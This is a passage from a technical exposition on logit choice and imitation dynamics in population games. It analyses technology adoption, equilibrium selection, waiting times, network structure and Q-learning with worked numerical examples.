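Substituting m = 2x − 1 turns it into the condition for a logit equilibrium with gain g(x) = 2h + 2J(2x − 1). This gain has slope 4J, so the condition that β times the slope is at most 4 becomes βJ ≤ 1, which is their threshold when there is no private preference. The wallet corresponds to J = 0.25 and h = 0.05, a strong wish to conform and a slight private preference for adopting.

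When h isn't zero, Blume and Durlauf find a single solution below a critical β. It has the same sign as h, so most people choose what they privately prefer. Above the critical β there are three solutions, and in two of them most people choose the opposite. Those two solutions never appear if h is at least as large as J, which for the wallet would require a running cost of zero or less.

Brock and Durlauf use the multiple solutions to help explain why groups in similar circumstances can behave very differently. Blume and Durlauf mention high-school dropout rates as an application. Two towns may therefore differ greatly in adoption because they started on opposite sides of a critical mass, even if their residents don't differ in income, taste or rationality.

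More outcomes are possible when people have different private preferences. Suppose half the population privately prefers adopting and the other half prefers abstaining, by equal amounts. Blume and Durlauf show that there can then be five solutions. With J twice the size of the private preferences and a large β, adoption can settle near zero, 50% or 100%, with critical masses at about 25% and 75%. At 50%, everyone follows their own preference, and neither side is large enough to win over the other.

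Who interacts with whom also matters. In another example, five identical people stand in a line and care only about their immediate neighbours. With J = 1 and β = 2√2, in one equilibrium the first person chooses +1 with a probability of about 1%, the middle person with 50%, and the last with 99%. A model in which everyone responds to the overall average would not produce this pattern.

### Groups with different β

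Real populations include both careful and careless choosers. If everyone responds to the same overall share and reconsiders at the same rate, we can still use the 45-degree line to find rest points, because the fraction who adopt is the average of the groups' logit curves. There is then only one rest point if the average β is at most 4 divided by the largest slope of g.

Above that level, the average alone no longer predicts the outcome. Suppose 60% of people have β = 5 and 40% have β = 10, so the average is 7. If everyone had β = 7, wallet adoption would stall at 14%. The mixed population reaches 96.5%, because the noisier group (β = 5) adopts often enough when adoption is low to keep the total growing. If the two groups are equal in size, adoption stops at about 15%. The trap disappears once the noisier group makes up about 54% of the population.

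*Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Phi and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies a population of humans and machines in which the machines have the higher β. The gain has the same form as the wallet's, except that each member responds only to the members they are connected to. A planner can create a limited number of connections and wants as many members as possible to choose the option that is better for everyone if all choose it.

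There is a single rest point if, for every member, β times the fraction of the population that member is connected to is less than 4. In one numerical example, half the members are machines with β = 3.99, half are humans with β = 2, and the running cost is 0.3. The best plan found connects machines to each other first, then humans to machines, and humans to each other last. With half of all possible connections, this plan leads to 66% adoption, compared with 62% if the planner spreads connections evenly and 59% if human connections come first.

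Connecting the most rational members works well here because there is only one rest point, so adoption cannot get stuck at a low level. With a running cost of 0.3, adoption at that rest point is above 50%, and a higher β raises it further. Wang and colleagues keep β below 4 to guarantee a single rest point for every possible network. If everyone were connected and had the same β, a low rest point would appear only at β = 11. Machines with a higher β than that could stay at low adoption if they started there, and the planner might then do better to connect them to the noisier humans.

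## Which outcome does a finite population settle on, and how long does it take?

With a running cost of 0.4 and β = 10, an infinitely large population that starts without the digital wallet settles at 2.2% adoption and stays there. In a group of 50 people, enough of them will eventually happen to adopt at about the same time to push the group past the critical mass, and the rest will follow. The group can also return to low adoption if enough people happen to drop the wallet at about the same time. A finite population therefore never settles permanently, but it may spend nearly all its time close to one rest point.

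### How often each state occurs

Suppose there are N people, and a person's gain from adopting is k/N − c, where k is the number of other people who use the wallet and c is the running cost. The potential of a state with k users is

Φ(k) = k(k − 1)/(2N) − ck,

because someone who joins k existing users changes it by k/N − c, which is exactly their own gain.

Suppose two states differ only in whether one person, Ana, uses the wallet. Since everyone else does the same in both, she adopts with the same probability p in either state when her clock rings. She therefore moves the population from the state where she doesn't use the wallet to the one where she does at rate p, and back at rate 1 − p. Under the logit rule, p/(1 − p) = exp(βg), where g is her gain from adopting and also the difference in potential between the two states.

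If the population spends time in each state in proportion to exp(βΦ), the state in which Ana uses the wallet is exp(βg) times as common as the other. Moves between the two states then happen equally often in each direction. The same is true of every pair of neighbouring states, a condition called detailed balance, so no state becomes more or less common over time. At a finite β, any state can lead to any other, so there is only one long-run distribution, which physicists call the Gibbs distribution. Dong and Wu credit Blume's 1993 work with connecting it to noisy revision and the choice between equilibria.

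Any k of the N people can be the users, so the long-run probability of having k users is proportional to the number of ways to choose them times exp(βΦ(k)). In a large population this is roughly exp(NβΠ(x)), where Π is again the potential plus the entropy term. The population spends most of its time near the peaks of Π, which are the stable rest points. As N grows, it spends a larger share of its time near the highest peak.

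With c = 0.4 and β = 10, even a population of ten spends 92% of its time with everyone using the wallet and only 0.6% with no one using it.

Adoption is the more likely long-run outcome whenever the cost c is below 0.5. At c = 0.5, Π has the same value at x and 1 − x, so its two peaks are equally high. Lowering c below 0.5 adds (0.5 − c)x to Π, which raises the high-adoption peak more than the low-adoption one. This holds for every β that gives Π two peaks, and the more likely outcome is also the risk-dominant one.

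### How long the wait is

To get from 2.2% adoption to the critical mass at 33%, the population has to pass through states that it rarely visits. Π drops by 0.0161 between these two shares, so a share of 33% is rarer than a share of 2.2% by a factor of roughly exp(0.161N). The wait grows with N at the same exponential rate.

The exact average can be worked out from the long-run probabilities P(k). Per unit of time, the population goes from k users to k + 1 on average P(k)(N − k)p(k) times, where p(k) is the probability that an abstainer who reconsiders adopts. It spends a fraction P(0) + … + P(k) of its time with k users or fewer. Dividing this fraction by the number of crossings gives the average time it takes to get from k users to k + 1. Adding up these times from zero users to half the population gives the following waits for c = 0.4 and β = 10:

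| Population | Average wait for half to adopt | If people reconsider monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 780 units | 65 years |
| 50 | 100,000 units | 8,400 years |
| 100 | about 300 million units | about 26 million years |

The last row uses the approximation 30·exp(0.161N), which is within 5% of the exact value for 20 and 50 people. The wait to move from high adoption to low grows roughly like exp(1.14N). A higher β makes the wait for adoption longer, and at β = 100 the exponent is about 7.3N instead of 0.161N.

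At β = 5 there is no low-adoption rest point to escape from, and even a very large population reaches 50% adoption in 5.8 units of time.

The mixing time is how long it takes until the starting state no longer matters and every state is about as likely as in the Gibbs distribution. At β = 10 it grows exponentially with N, because a population that starts without the wallet has to make the same rare crossing. At β = 5, once the share is near its rest point, the remaining gap shrinks like e^(−rt), with r = 0.70. The starting state stops mattering roughly when this gap is smaller than the random fluctuations, which are of order 1/√N. That takes about ln N/(2r) units of time, or 5 for a thousand people and 10 for a million, plus the time needed to get near the rest point.

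### Large population first, or long time first

For c = 0.4 and β = 10, the deterministic equation gives 2.2% adoption, while the Gibbs distribution gives nearly 100%. Both correctly describe the same people using the same choice rule, but the deterministic equation takes the limit of infinite population before the limit of infinite time, and the Gibbs distribution takes them in the reverse order.

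If the population size N becomes infinitely large while the observation period stays fixed, the share follows the logit dynamic. Waiting longer afterwards doesn't move the share past the critical mass, because no random fluctuations are left to push it across. If the observation period becomes infinitely long first, and N grows only afterwards, the population crosses the critical mass many times in both directions, and the time it spends on each side follows the Gibbs distribution.

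As Dong and Wu point out, keeping some noise in the deterministic equation doesn't help, because the equation has already averaged over individual choices.

For a city of a million people with β = 10, the 2.2% is the useful prediction, because any other outcome would take longer than the age of the universe to appear. The Gibbs distribution is more informative for a committee of ten.

With two options and a broad class of noisy best-response rules, including logit, the long-run distribution behaves the same way whether the noise vanishes before the population grows, afterwards, or at the same time. Sandholm (2010) proved this in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*.

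He contrasts this with earlier work by Binmore and Samuelson on people who imitate others and occasionally switch at random. In a crowding case like the navigation app, a large population of imitators with a fixed rate of random switching stays near the mixed equilibrium. But if random switching becomes rare enough in a population of fixed size, everyone chooses the same option almost all the time, because once they do, there is nobody choosing another option to copy.

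### Institutions with different costs

Dong and Wu apply the Gibbs distribution to their model of financial institutions, which decide whether to use a government's bonds as a common benchmark. An institution that adopts the benchmark gains bx − c, where b measures the benchmark's quality, x is the share of institutions that adopt it, and c is the institution's running cost. Running costs differ between institutions, with one most common level and very few near zero.

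Under best response, an institution adopts if its cost is below bx, where b is the technology's quality and x is the fraction of institutions that adopt. If F(c) is the fraction with costs of at most c, a network of size x is an equilibrium when x = F(bx). The marginal adopter has cost c = bx, so the network requires quality b = c/F(c). The minimum of c/F(c) is therefore the lowest quality that can sustain any network. The network that needs the least quality is of intermediate size, because a small network offers too few partners and a large one must include institutions with high costs.

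Long-run selection requires more. If the institutions with the lowest costs adopt first, the potential per institution is

bx²/2 − C(x),

where C(x) is their total cost. Zero adoption has a potential of zero. The long run, with a large population and vanishing noise, therefore favours a network only if b exceeds the smallest value of 2C(x)/x². Dong and Wu prove that this threshold is always higher than the one for sustaining a network, but less than twice as high.

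The two thresholds differ because at the lower one, the benefit of the network just covers the cost to its last member. At every smaller size, the benefit is less than the cost to the next institution to join. The potential adds up these shortfalls, so it is still negative when a network first becomes sustainable.

The factor of two arises when everyone has the same cost c. Full adoption is then an equilibrium if b ≥ c, but the population favours it in the long run only if b > 2c. For the wallet, b = 1, so these conditions are c ≤ 1 and c < 0.5. Differences in cost bring the thresholds closer together. If the density of costs is c·exp(−c), for example, a network can sustain itself once quality reaches 3.35, and the population favours it in the long run once quality passes 3.59.

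| Quality b | Critical mass | Larger equilibrium | Favoured in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | none | none | no adoption |
| 3.45 | 39% | 68% | no adoption |
| 4 | 22% | 86% | 86% adoption |

At a quality of 3.45, a network of 68% survives small losses, although the Gibbs distribution gives it almost no weight. This is probably only a minor concern for a government that already has such a network, provided there are many institutions and little noise. Dong and Wu note that the benefits depend on total use, and that in such settings the wait grows exponentially with the population. The higher threshold is a better guide to small groups or noisy choices than to an established market with thousands of participants.

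### Support that launches a network

An institution that adopts also gives existing users a total benefit of bx, but ignores this when it decides. The total surplus of a network is bx² − C(x), which is the potential at twice the quality. A network can therefore be worth having at half the quality that long-run selection requires. In the example, half that quality is 1.79, below the 3.35 needed for a network to sustain itself.

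Dong and Wu consider a matching payment of λbx to each user, financed by non-distorting taxes on people outside the market. The payment has the same effect on choices as raising the quality to (1 + λ)b. With full matching (λ = 1), the potential equals the total surplus, so the long run favours the share with the largest surplus. The government needn't know the cost of any individual institution.

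Matching can also be temporary. With a quality of 4, the critical mass is 22%, so an initial network of 10% shrinks to nothing without support. A match above 33% makes it grow, and with a match of 50% and exact best response, it passes 22% after about 1.8 units of time. The government can then stop paying, and the network keeps growing to 86%.

This works only if the network can sustain itself afterwards. At a quality of 3, adoption would fall back to zero whenever the payments stopped. If everyone chooses by best response, a match also does nothing for a network with no users, because the match is proportional to adoption.

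Quality in turn depends on how much debt the government issues. More debt makes the bonds easier to trade, but it spreads the same backing over more claims. Dong and Wu assume that quality first rises and then falls as debt grows. As a result, only a middle range of debt can support a network, and only a narrower range within it makes the network the long-run outcome. When debt passes the upper end of the wider range, the larger equilibrium disappears. The bonds then abruptly lose the part of their price that comes from common use, although the expected payment to holders has barely changed.

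### When the wait stays short

Much of the theory of long-run selection takes the limit as noise goes to zero, which makes the waits so long. In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Kreindler and Young (2011) asked how much noise a large, fully mixed population needs to leave the old technology quickly.

In their model, two people who both use the new technology get 1 + α each, two who both use the old one get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing, so the payoff gain α measures how much better the new technology is. Noise is easiest to interpret through the initial error rate, the probability that a person who reconsiders adopts when nobody else has. Rescaling the payoffs gives c = 1/(2 + α), so the wallet with c = 0.4 has a payoff gain of 50%. Its initial error rate is 1/(1 + exp(0.4β)), which is 1.8% at β = 10 and 12% at β = 5.

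Kreindler and Young find a critical noise level for each payoff gain. Below it, the expected wait until a majority adopts grows exponentially with the population. Above it, the low rest point disappears, and the expected wait stays below a fixed limit regardless of the population's size.

For the wallet, the critical β of 6.9 corresponds to an initial error rate of about 6%. At an error rate of 5%, the payoff gain has to exceed 74%. At error rates above about 12%, any positive gain is enough. Kreindler and Young put typical waits at 20 to 50 revisions per person when the initial error rate is about 5%. A difference of one or two percentage points in how often people try something that nobody else uses can therefore determine whether adoption takes a few years or practically forever.

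Limited information can also help. Kreindler and Young describe an earlier result of Sandholm's for people who choose the best response to a small random sample of others. Suppose everyone who reconsiders asks two random people whether they use the wallet. With c = 0.4, one user out of two is enough to make it look worthwhile, so a person adopts with probability 1 − (1 − x)². This is larger than x whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1, so any initial group of users tends to grow, even though nobody makes mistakes in responding to what they see.

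### Who interacts with whom

People often care about a few contacts rather than the whole population. Suppose people are arranged in a ring and exchange money only with their two neighbours. With c = 0.4, a person with one neighbour who uses the wallet gains 0.1 by adopting. At β = 10, a non-user beside a cluster of users adopts 73% of the time they reconsider, and a user at the edge of the cluster leaves 27% of the time. Clusters therefore tend to grow, and they start independently all around the ring. Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait on a ring doesn't grow with the population, whereas a fully mixed group of 50 with the same β and cost takes 100,000 units of time.

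Montanari and Saberi studied adoption under logit choice on many kinds of network in 2010 and found, as Kreindler and Young report, that local clusters speed it up and well-connected networks slow it down. Adding random long-distance links to a network of neighbours slows adoption, although it speeds up the spread of disease. One infected contact can be enough to infect a person, but one contact with a wallet often isn't enough to make adopting one worthwhile. The result applies as noise vanishes, so the waits are very long even in the networks that count as fast.

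In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Kreindler and Young (2012) found conditions under which adoption is fast in any network. They start with regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The share of users among a person's neighbours can differ from one person to the next, but its average across everyone always equals the share of users in the whole population.

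A string stretched tightly underneath the curve of adoption probabilities never lies above the curve and never bends downwards. The average adoption probability is therefore at least as high as the string at the overall share x, however the users are distributed. If the string lies above the 45-degree line at x = 0.5, it also does so at every lower share, and adoption is expected to grow until half the population has adopted. In regular networks, this takes at most 0.42/μ units of time on average, where μ is the height of the string above the line at x = 0.5.

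This condition holds for every regular network if the initial error rate is at least 5% and the payoff gain exceeds 83%. The 83% threshold is only slightly higher than the 74% needed in a fully mixed population with a 5% error rate.

For other networks, Kreindler and Young weight each user by their number of links, and the upper limit on the wait becomes 1/μ. With an initial error rate of at least 5% and a payoff gain of at least 150%, the average wait in any network is less than 80 revisions per person. In one of their examples, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one, people review their choice once a week, and they initially choose the best response nine times out of ten. It then becomes widely used in less than seven months.

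Weighting people by their number of links can make adoption look more widespread than it is. In a star network, where one central person is linked to everyone else and there are no other links, the weighted share of adopters reaches one half as soon as the central person adopts. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by counting people equally. Its limit also covers networks in which influence runs in only one direction and networks that change over time.

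Arieli and colleagues replace the adoption curve with a straight line that lies below it, which can only slow adoption down. Choosing by this line is equivalent to a procedure in which a person, with some fixed probability, tosses a biased coin to decide and otherwise copies a random contact. Every choice then traces back through a chain of copying to either a coin toss or someone's original choice. The expected share of people whose choice traces back to a coin toss grows at the same speed in every network, so Arieli and colleagues can put an upper bound on the wait without knowing who copies whom.

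The limits can be compared for the wallet at β = 5, starting with no users:

| Who interacts with whom | Average time until half adopt |
|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone, very large population | 5.8 units |
| Very large regular network | at most 9.9 |
| Any fixed two-way network, weighting people by links | at most 43 |
| Any network, including one-way and changing ones | at most 184 |

The figure for regular networks also comes from a formula by Arieli and colleagues. The limits are worst cases, and adoption is probably much faster on most networks. But even 184 units is short compared with the waits at β = 10. Neither general limit applies there, because the adoption curve dips too far below the 45-degree line.

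Even then, adoption is fast in some networks. In a star, everyone except the central person looks only at what that person does. At β = 10, the central person adopts the wallet by chance about once in 50 revisions, and nearly everyone else follows when they next reconsider. Arieli and colleagues give a formula by which the average wait for half adoption in a very large star is at most about 113 time units. They also show that the wait can be much longer in regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. It grows exponentially with that number when the target is a share at which the adoption curve lies below the 45-degree line.

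The star loses its users just as easily. The central person abandons the wallet by mistake about once in 400 revisions, and the others then leave too. Arieli and colleagues prove that a large star always drops below half adoption within a bounded expected time if the central person sometimes makes this mistake and fewer than half of people adopt when none of their contacts do. In regular networks where adoption is fast, by contrast, the expected time until a substantial decline grows exponentially with the population. A company that relies on one influential customer may therefore see fast adoption that it can't count on to last.

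### Does the kind of noise matter?

The Gibbs distribution is specific to logit choice. Other rules can favour a different outcome in the long run, even if they all approach best response as noise vanishes. What matters is how quickly each kind of mistake becomes rare. Sandholm writes the probability of a mistake that loses d as roughly exp(−β·cost), when β is large. Translated into β, his costs are:

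- 1 under constant error, where people choose wrongly equally often whatever is at stake;
- d under logit;
- d²/4 under probit, which comes from normally distributed payoff shocks.

To leave zero adoption, people have to adopt by mistake at every adoption share where abstaining is better. Adding up the payoff lost by adopting at each of these shares shows how hard it is to leave zero adoption. The same sum for abstaining, over the shares where adopting is better, shows how hard it is to leave full adoption. In the long run, the population spends most of its time in the state that is harder to leave.

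The next table gives the difficulty of leaving zero adoption, then the difficulty of leaving full adoption. For two of the technologies, the gain jumps at 70% adoption.

| Gain from adopting | Constant error | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6: adoption | 0.08, 0.18: adoption | 0.005, 0.018: adoption |
| −0.1 below 70%, 1 above | 0.7, 0.3: no adoption | 0.07, 0.3: adoption | 0.002, 0.075: adoption |
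| −0.4 below 70%, 0.8 above | 0.7, 0.3: no adoption | 0.28, 0.24: no adoption | 0.028, 0.048: adoption |

With constant error, the outcome depends only on how many people have to make a mistake, so the 70% threshold decides it. With logit, it also depends on how much each of them loses by making that mistake. Probit gives large losses even more weight, which makes full adoption hard to leave when people lose a lot by abandoning the technology.

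All these rules agree when the gain is linear. Sandholm also found the exact condition for agreement in other cases. For every a ≥ 0, one option must be better by at least a over a larger range of adoption shares than the other option is. The wallet meets this condition because adopting is better by at least a over a range of 0.6 − a, and abstaining over a range of only 0.4 − a. If neither option meets the condition, predicting the long-run outcome requires knowing how people make mistakes. Sandholm notes, citing Bergin and Lipman, that general predictions are impossible if the probability of a mistake can depend on the adoption share in any way.

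Linear gains no longer guarantee agreement if there are two separate groups. *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) compares equilibria in such games by finding the most likely sequence of mistakes that leads out of each.

Suppose there are as many shops as customers. Shops lose 0.65 by accepting the wallet if no customers use it, and 0.35 by refusing it if all customers do. Customers prefer the wallet once 30% of shops accept it, but they have ten times as much at stake as shops, so under logit and probit the easiest way out of either equilibrium is through mistakes by shops. To leave zero adoption, 30% of shops must each make a mistake that loses 0.65. To leave full adoption, 70% must each make one that loses 0.35. Under logit, multiplying the share of shops by the loss gives 0.195 and 0.245, so full adoption is harder to leave. It is also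 harder to leave under constant error, by 0.35 to 0.30. Under probit, which squares the losses, zero adoption is harder to leave, by about 0.063 to 0.043 on Staudigl's scale.

The calculation is harder with more than two options because there are many possible routes between equilibria. Sandholm and Staudigl (2014), in *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I*, let the noise vanish first and then let the population grow, which turns the search for the most likely route into a continuous optimisation problem. They find that the most likely route from one established technology to another may involve some people mistakenly choosing a third.

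## How does logit choice differ from imitation?

Under the logit rule, a person who reconsiders compares the two options. Many models of adoption assume instead that people compare themselves with others and copy those who do better. The simplest imitation model leads to the replicator dynamic, which biologists first used to describe how successful traits spread through reproduction.

### Copying people who do better

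Suppose that when a person gets a chance to revise their choice, they look at one randomly chosen member of the population. If that member uses the other option and has a higher payoff, the person copies them with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs, scaled so that it never exceeds 1.

When g is positive, an abstainer meets an adopter with probability x and copies them with probability g. Abstainers therefore become adopters at rate (1 − x)xg, and no adopter switches back. When g is negative, adopters become abstainers at rate x(1 − x)|g|. In both cases,

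dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x).

For snow tyres, g = 1 and the log-odds of x rise by 1 per unit of time. Going from 1% to 99% raises them by 2 ln 99, so it takes about 9.2 units. Under the logit rule with β = 5, the same change takes 5.7 units.

These times depend on a conventional choice of time scale. The figure of 9.2 holds if people look at one other person per unit of time and always copy a user of the better option when the gain is 1. If they looked at two people, it would be 4.6. In *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, Golman (2010) treats two dynamics as identical if they pass through the same states, even at different speeds, because time in these models has no inherent scale.

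The shapes of the curves don't depend on the convention. The replicator path is S-shaped and takes as long to go from 1% to 50% as from 50% to 99%. The logit path takes 0.7 time units to reach 50% and another 5.0 to reach 99%. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% delays the imitators by 2.3 units but the logit population by less than 0.01, because its members can adopt without first meeting a user.

### Where imitators stop

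If nobody has snow tyres, there is nobody to copy, so imitators never adopt them. Zero adoption is therefore a rest point of the replicator dynamic, even though everyone would gain by switching. Full adoption is also a rest point, whatever the payoffs.

| Technology | Replicator rest points | Not Nash equilibria | Stable | Logit rest point, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow tyres | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.993 |
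| Navigation app | 0, 0.8, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.664 |
| Digital wallet | 0, 0.4, 1 | none | 0, 1 | 0.936 |

The rest points that aren't Nash equilibria are unstable, so a few users of the missing option are enough to move the population away. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, prove more generally that in games with a potential, imitators approach the Nash equilibria of the game limited to the options in use at the start.

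When both options are in use, imitators always move towards the better one, because dx/dt has the same sign as g. A wallet that starts at 35% therefore dies out, as it does under best response, whereas its share rises to nearly 100% in a logit population with β = 12. The navigation app settles at exactly 80% among imitators because copying stops when the payoffs are equal. In these respects, imitation is closer to best response than logit choice is at a moderate β. Gavin and colleagues point out that the stable rest points of the logit dynamic approach those of the replicator dynamic as β grows, even though the two rules work differently.

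However, imitators switch slowly when payoffs are nearly equal, because each person copies with a probability equal to the payoff gain. Starting from 41%, where the gain is only 0.01, the wallet's share reaches 92% in two units of time under best response but takes almost 18 under the replicator dynamic.

The false rest points disappear if people sometimes consider an option picked at random, instead of another person's option, and switch only if its payoff is higher. Someone will then try snow tyres even if nobody has them, and every rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

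### What people need to know

In the models of Zino and colleagues, people know only their own payoff and the payoffs of those they meet. Another version of imitation that leads to the replicator requires even less information, because a dissatisfied person copies whoever they meet, regardless of how well that person is doing. A logit chooser has to judge both options, including one they may never have used. For a new wallet, this could mean reading about its fees and checking which shops accept it.

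Gavin and colleagues argue that logit suits modern decisions better than imitation does because people now have so much information. That seems right for a product with published prices and reviews, but less convincing for a tool whose value becomes clear only after months of use, where a colleague's experience may be the best evidence available.

Someone who copies also assumes that what is good for another person is good for them. A person whose car stays in the garage all winter might buy snow tyres because a neighbour is pleased with them. A logit chooser in the same position would count not driving in winter as a reason not to buy them.

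### The Fermi rule: a familiar formula with a different meaning

In a popular version of imitation, a person looks at one other member of the population and copies them with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(their payoff − own payoff))).

Researchers call this the Fermi rule because physicists know the function as the Fermi function. Logit choice uses the same logistic function, and the parameter often has the same symbol and a similar name. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026), for example, calls β the "choice intensity" of a Fermi imitator. This overlap is probably the most common source of confusion between logit choice and imitation.

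To find the path, write σ(u) for 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Abstainers meet adopters and copy them at rate x(1 − x)σ(βg), and adopters copy abstainers at rate x(1 − x)σ(−βg). The difference between σ(u) and σ(−u) is tanh(u/2), so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)tanh(βg/2).

The hyperbolic tangent is zero only when g is zero, so for every positive β the rest points are 0, 1 and any share at which g = 0. A higher β makes the population move faster but doesn't change where it settles. The next table shows this for snow tyres, starting from 1%.

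| β | Final share, logit | Final share, Fermi | Time to 50%, logit | Time to 50%, Fermi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | never | never |
| 1 | 73.1% | 100% | 1.14 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 0.69 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 100% | 0.68 | 4.6 |

People make mistakes under both rules, but a Fermi imitator errs by copying someone who is worse off, and such people become rare as the better option spreads. A logit chooser can return to the worse option even when nobody else uses it.

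*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) is not quite right in stating either that the Fermi rule gives the replicator dynamic when its parameter β is 1 or that it gives the best-response dynamic when β goes to infinity. At β = 1, the equation contains tanh(g/2) instead of the gain g, so it is close to the replicator at half speed when gains are small. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) notes that the Fermi process doesn't reproduce the replicator in general. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that the copying probability becomes a step function as β goes to infinity, so people copy anyone who does better. For snow tyres this gives dx/dt = x(1 − x), whereas best response gives 1 − x. With two options, the mistake affects only the timing if both are in use, but it affects the outcome if nobody has adopted yet.

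Under Fermi imitation, β leaves the direction of change unaffected only if everyone who uses the same option gets the same payoff. Suppose abstaining always pays 0, while adopting pays 0.1 on four days out of five and −1 on the fifth, for an average of −0.12. If people compare payoffs from single days, imitators with β = 1 give up the technology, but at β = 50 it spreads because adopters earn more than abstainers on most days.

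The replicator avoids this because its copying probability is proportional to the payoff difference, so the average probability depends only on the average difference. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, uses this property to derive the replicator for people who compare the results of single encounters. He shows that the derivation fails for nonlinear rules such as Fermi's.

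In a finite population, the technology can also disappear by chance. Traulsen's *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* studies this for the Fermi rule. When the gain is fixed, the number of users is exp(βg) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. A technology with a single user in a large population therefore dies out with probability exp(−βg), which is 37% for snow tyres at β = 1. Imitators can't bring it back because they have no one to copy, but under the logit rule the next person to reconsider might still adopt it.

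### Imitating everyone at once

The imitative logit rule weights each option by its popularity before applying the logit formula. A person who reconsiders adopts with probability

p = x·exp(βg)/(1 − x + x·exp(βg)).

The log-odds of p are the log-odds of x plus βg. Matějka and McKay derive the same formula for choices where learning about the options takes effort, except that theirs uses the person's initial inclination to adopt instead of the adoption share. So one could read the rule as describing people who start from what is popular and then investigate.

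The rest points are the same as the replicator's, since p = x only if g = 0 or everyone has made the same choice, but the path is much faster. When 1% of people have snow tyres and β = 5, 60% of those who reconsider adopt them. The share reaches 99% in 4.66 units of time, sooner than under the ordinary logit rule, because mistakes vanish as the tyres become universal. As β grows, the path approaches the best-response path from any starting share above zero. Imitation is therefore slow when people learn from one acquaintance at a time, but it isn't inherently slow.

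In another version, a person meets one other member of the population and copies them with the logit probability of that member's option. With two options, this again gives the Fermi equation. For large β, it becomes the dynamic Golman calls imitate-the-best, in which people copy only users of the currently best option. He shows that it follows a best-response path at a different speed as long as all options are in use.

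### How imitation leads to a logit rule with rising β

There is also an exact link between the replicator and the logit rule. Dividing the replicator equation by x(1 − x) shows that the log-odds of x change at rate g(x). If the population starts at an even split, the log-odds at time t are therefore the sum of all past gains, which is t times their average, ḡ. Solving for x gives

x(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−tḡ)).

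This is the logit rule with β = t, applied to the average gain so far. *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, 2009) proves it for any number of options. A different starting share adds a constant to the log-odds that matters less as t grows. The population therefore behaves as if it were becoming more rational about its past, although each member only copies people who do better.

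*Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) draws a similar distinction between the logit and replicator dynamics. The logit dynamic describes how the average of past choices moves when people respond noisily to that average. The replicator dynamic arises when people respond to accumulated payoffs, which keep growing, so a fixed amount of noise matters less over time.

Hofbauer and colleagues conclude that the time average of a replicator path follows the best-response dynamic with shrinking errors when time is measured on a logarithmic scale. In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, for example, imitators circle the even split forever, but their average behaviour converges to it. They also show that an imitating population that starts with every option in use can settle only at a Nash equilibrium.

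Another of their results limits how much imitators lose. Compared with choosing the same option throughout, the population's average member never falls behind by more than −ln of that option's starting share. For snow tyres that start at 1%, the limit is 4.6 units of payoff, however long the population continues. A logit population with β = 5 loses only about 1 unit while the tyres spread, but then keeps losing 0.0067 per unit of time through mistakes. After about 540 units it has lost more than the imitators ever will. (If the noise reflects personal tastes, these aren't losses.)

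Despite this link, imitation and best response may select different equilibria. Golman constructs a family of games with five options in which a tempting option does well at first but dies out once it becomes popular. From nearly every starting point, imitate-the-best leads to one equilibrium and the replicator to another. If people switch between the two rules, nearly every path leads to a third equilibrium, even if they rarely use one of the rules.

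### Learning with a fading memory

Boltzmann Q-learning, the model behind the tax proposal of Leonardos and colleagues, combines features of the replicator and logit dynamics. Each person keeps a score for each option and chooses an option by applying the logit rule to the scores. Each score moves towards the option's current payoff at a rate proportional to the gap between them, so old payoffs gradually lose influence.

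Let q be the score of adopting minus the score of abstaining. Then dq/dt = g(x) − q, and the log-odds of x equal βq. The log-odds therefore change at rate βg(x) minus the log-odds themselves, which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[βg(x) − ln(x/(1 − x))].

If x is strictly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is zero only when the log-odds equal βg(x), which is the condition for a logit equilibrium. The two dynamics therefore have the same rest points in that range. Linearising around one of them gives the same local rate as in the logit dynamic, so the same rest points are stable. Zero and full adoption are formally rest points as well, but they would require an infinite difference in scores.

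Adoption follows a different path under Q-learning than under the logit dynamic. When the wallet's share is 1% and β = 5, the share grows at 0.115 per unit of time under the logit dynamic and at 0.026 under Q-learning. Growth is slower under Q-learning because people who hardly ever adopt must overcome a strongly negative score.

Dividing the equation by β gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g(x) − (1/β) ln(x/(1 − x))],

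with time now measured in units that are β times shorter. As β grows, the logarithmic term vanishes and the replicator remains. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) interprets the two terms separately. The replicator term moves people towards higher payoffs, while the logarithmic term increases the variety of choices, like mutation in biology or exploration in learning.

With the change of time unit, snow tyres take 15.8 units to go from 1% to 99% at β = 5, compared with 3.2 on the original scale. At β = 100, they take 9.2 units on the new scale and 0.092 on the original. The time of 9.2 matches the replicator, but on the original scale people switch almost at once, because each of them keeps choosing afresh according to the scores instead of waiting for a clock to ring.

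The two sides of a market may learn with different noise levels. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) shows that two learners always approach a rest point if they keep exploring, but unequal noise levels can produce several rest points even in some games with a single Nash equilibrium. So more than one stable level of adoption needn't mean the underlying game has several equilibria.

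### When choices change the environment

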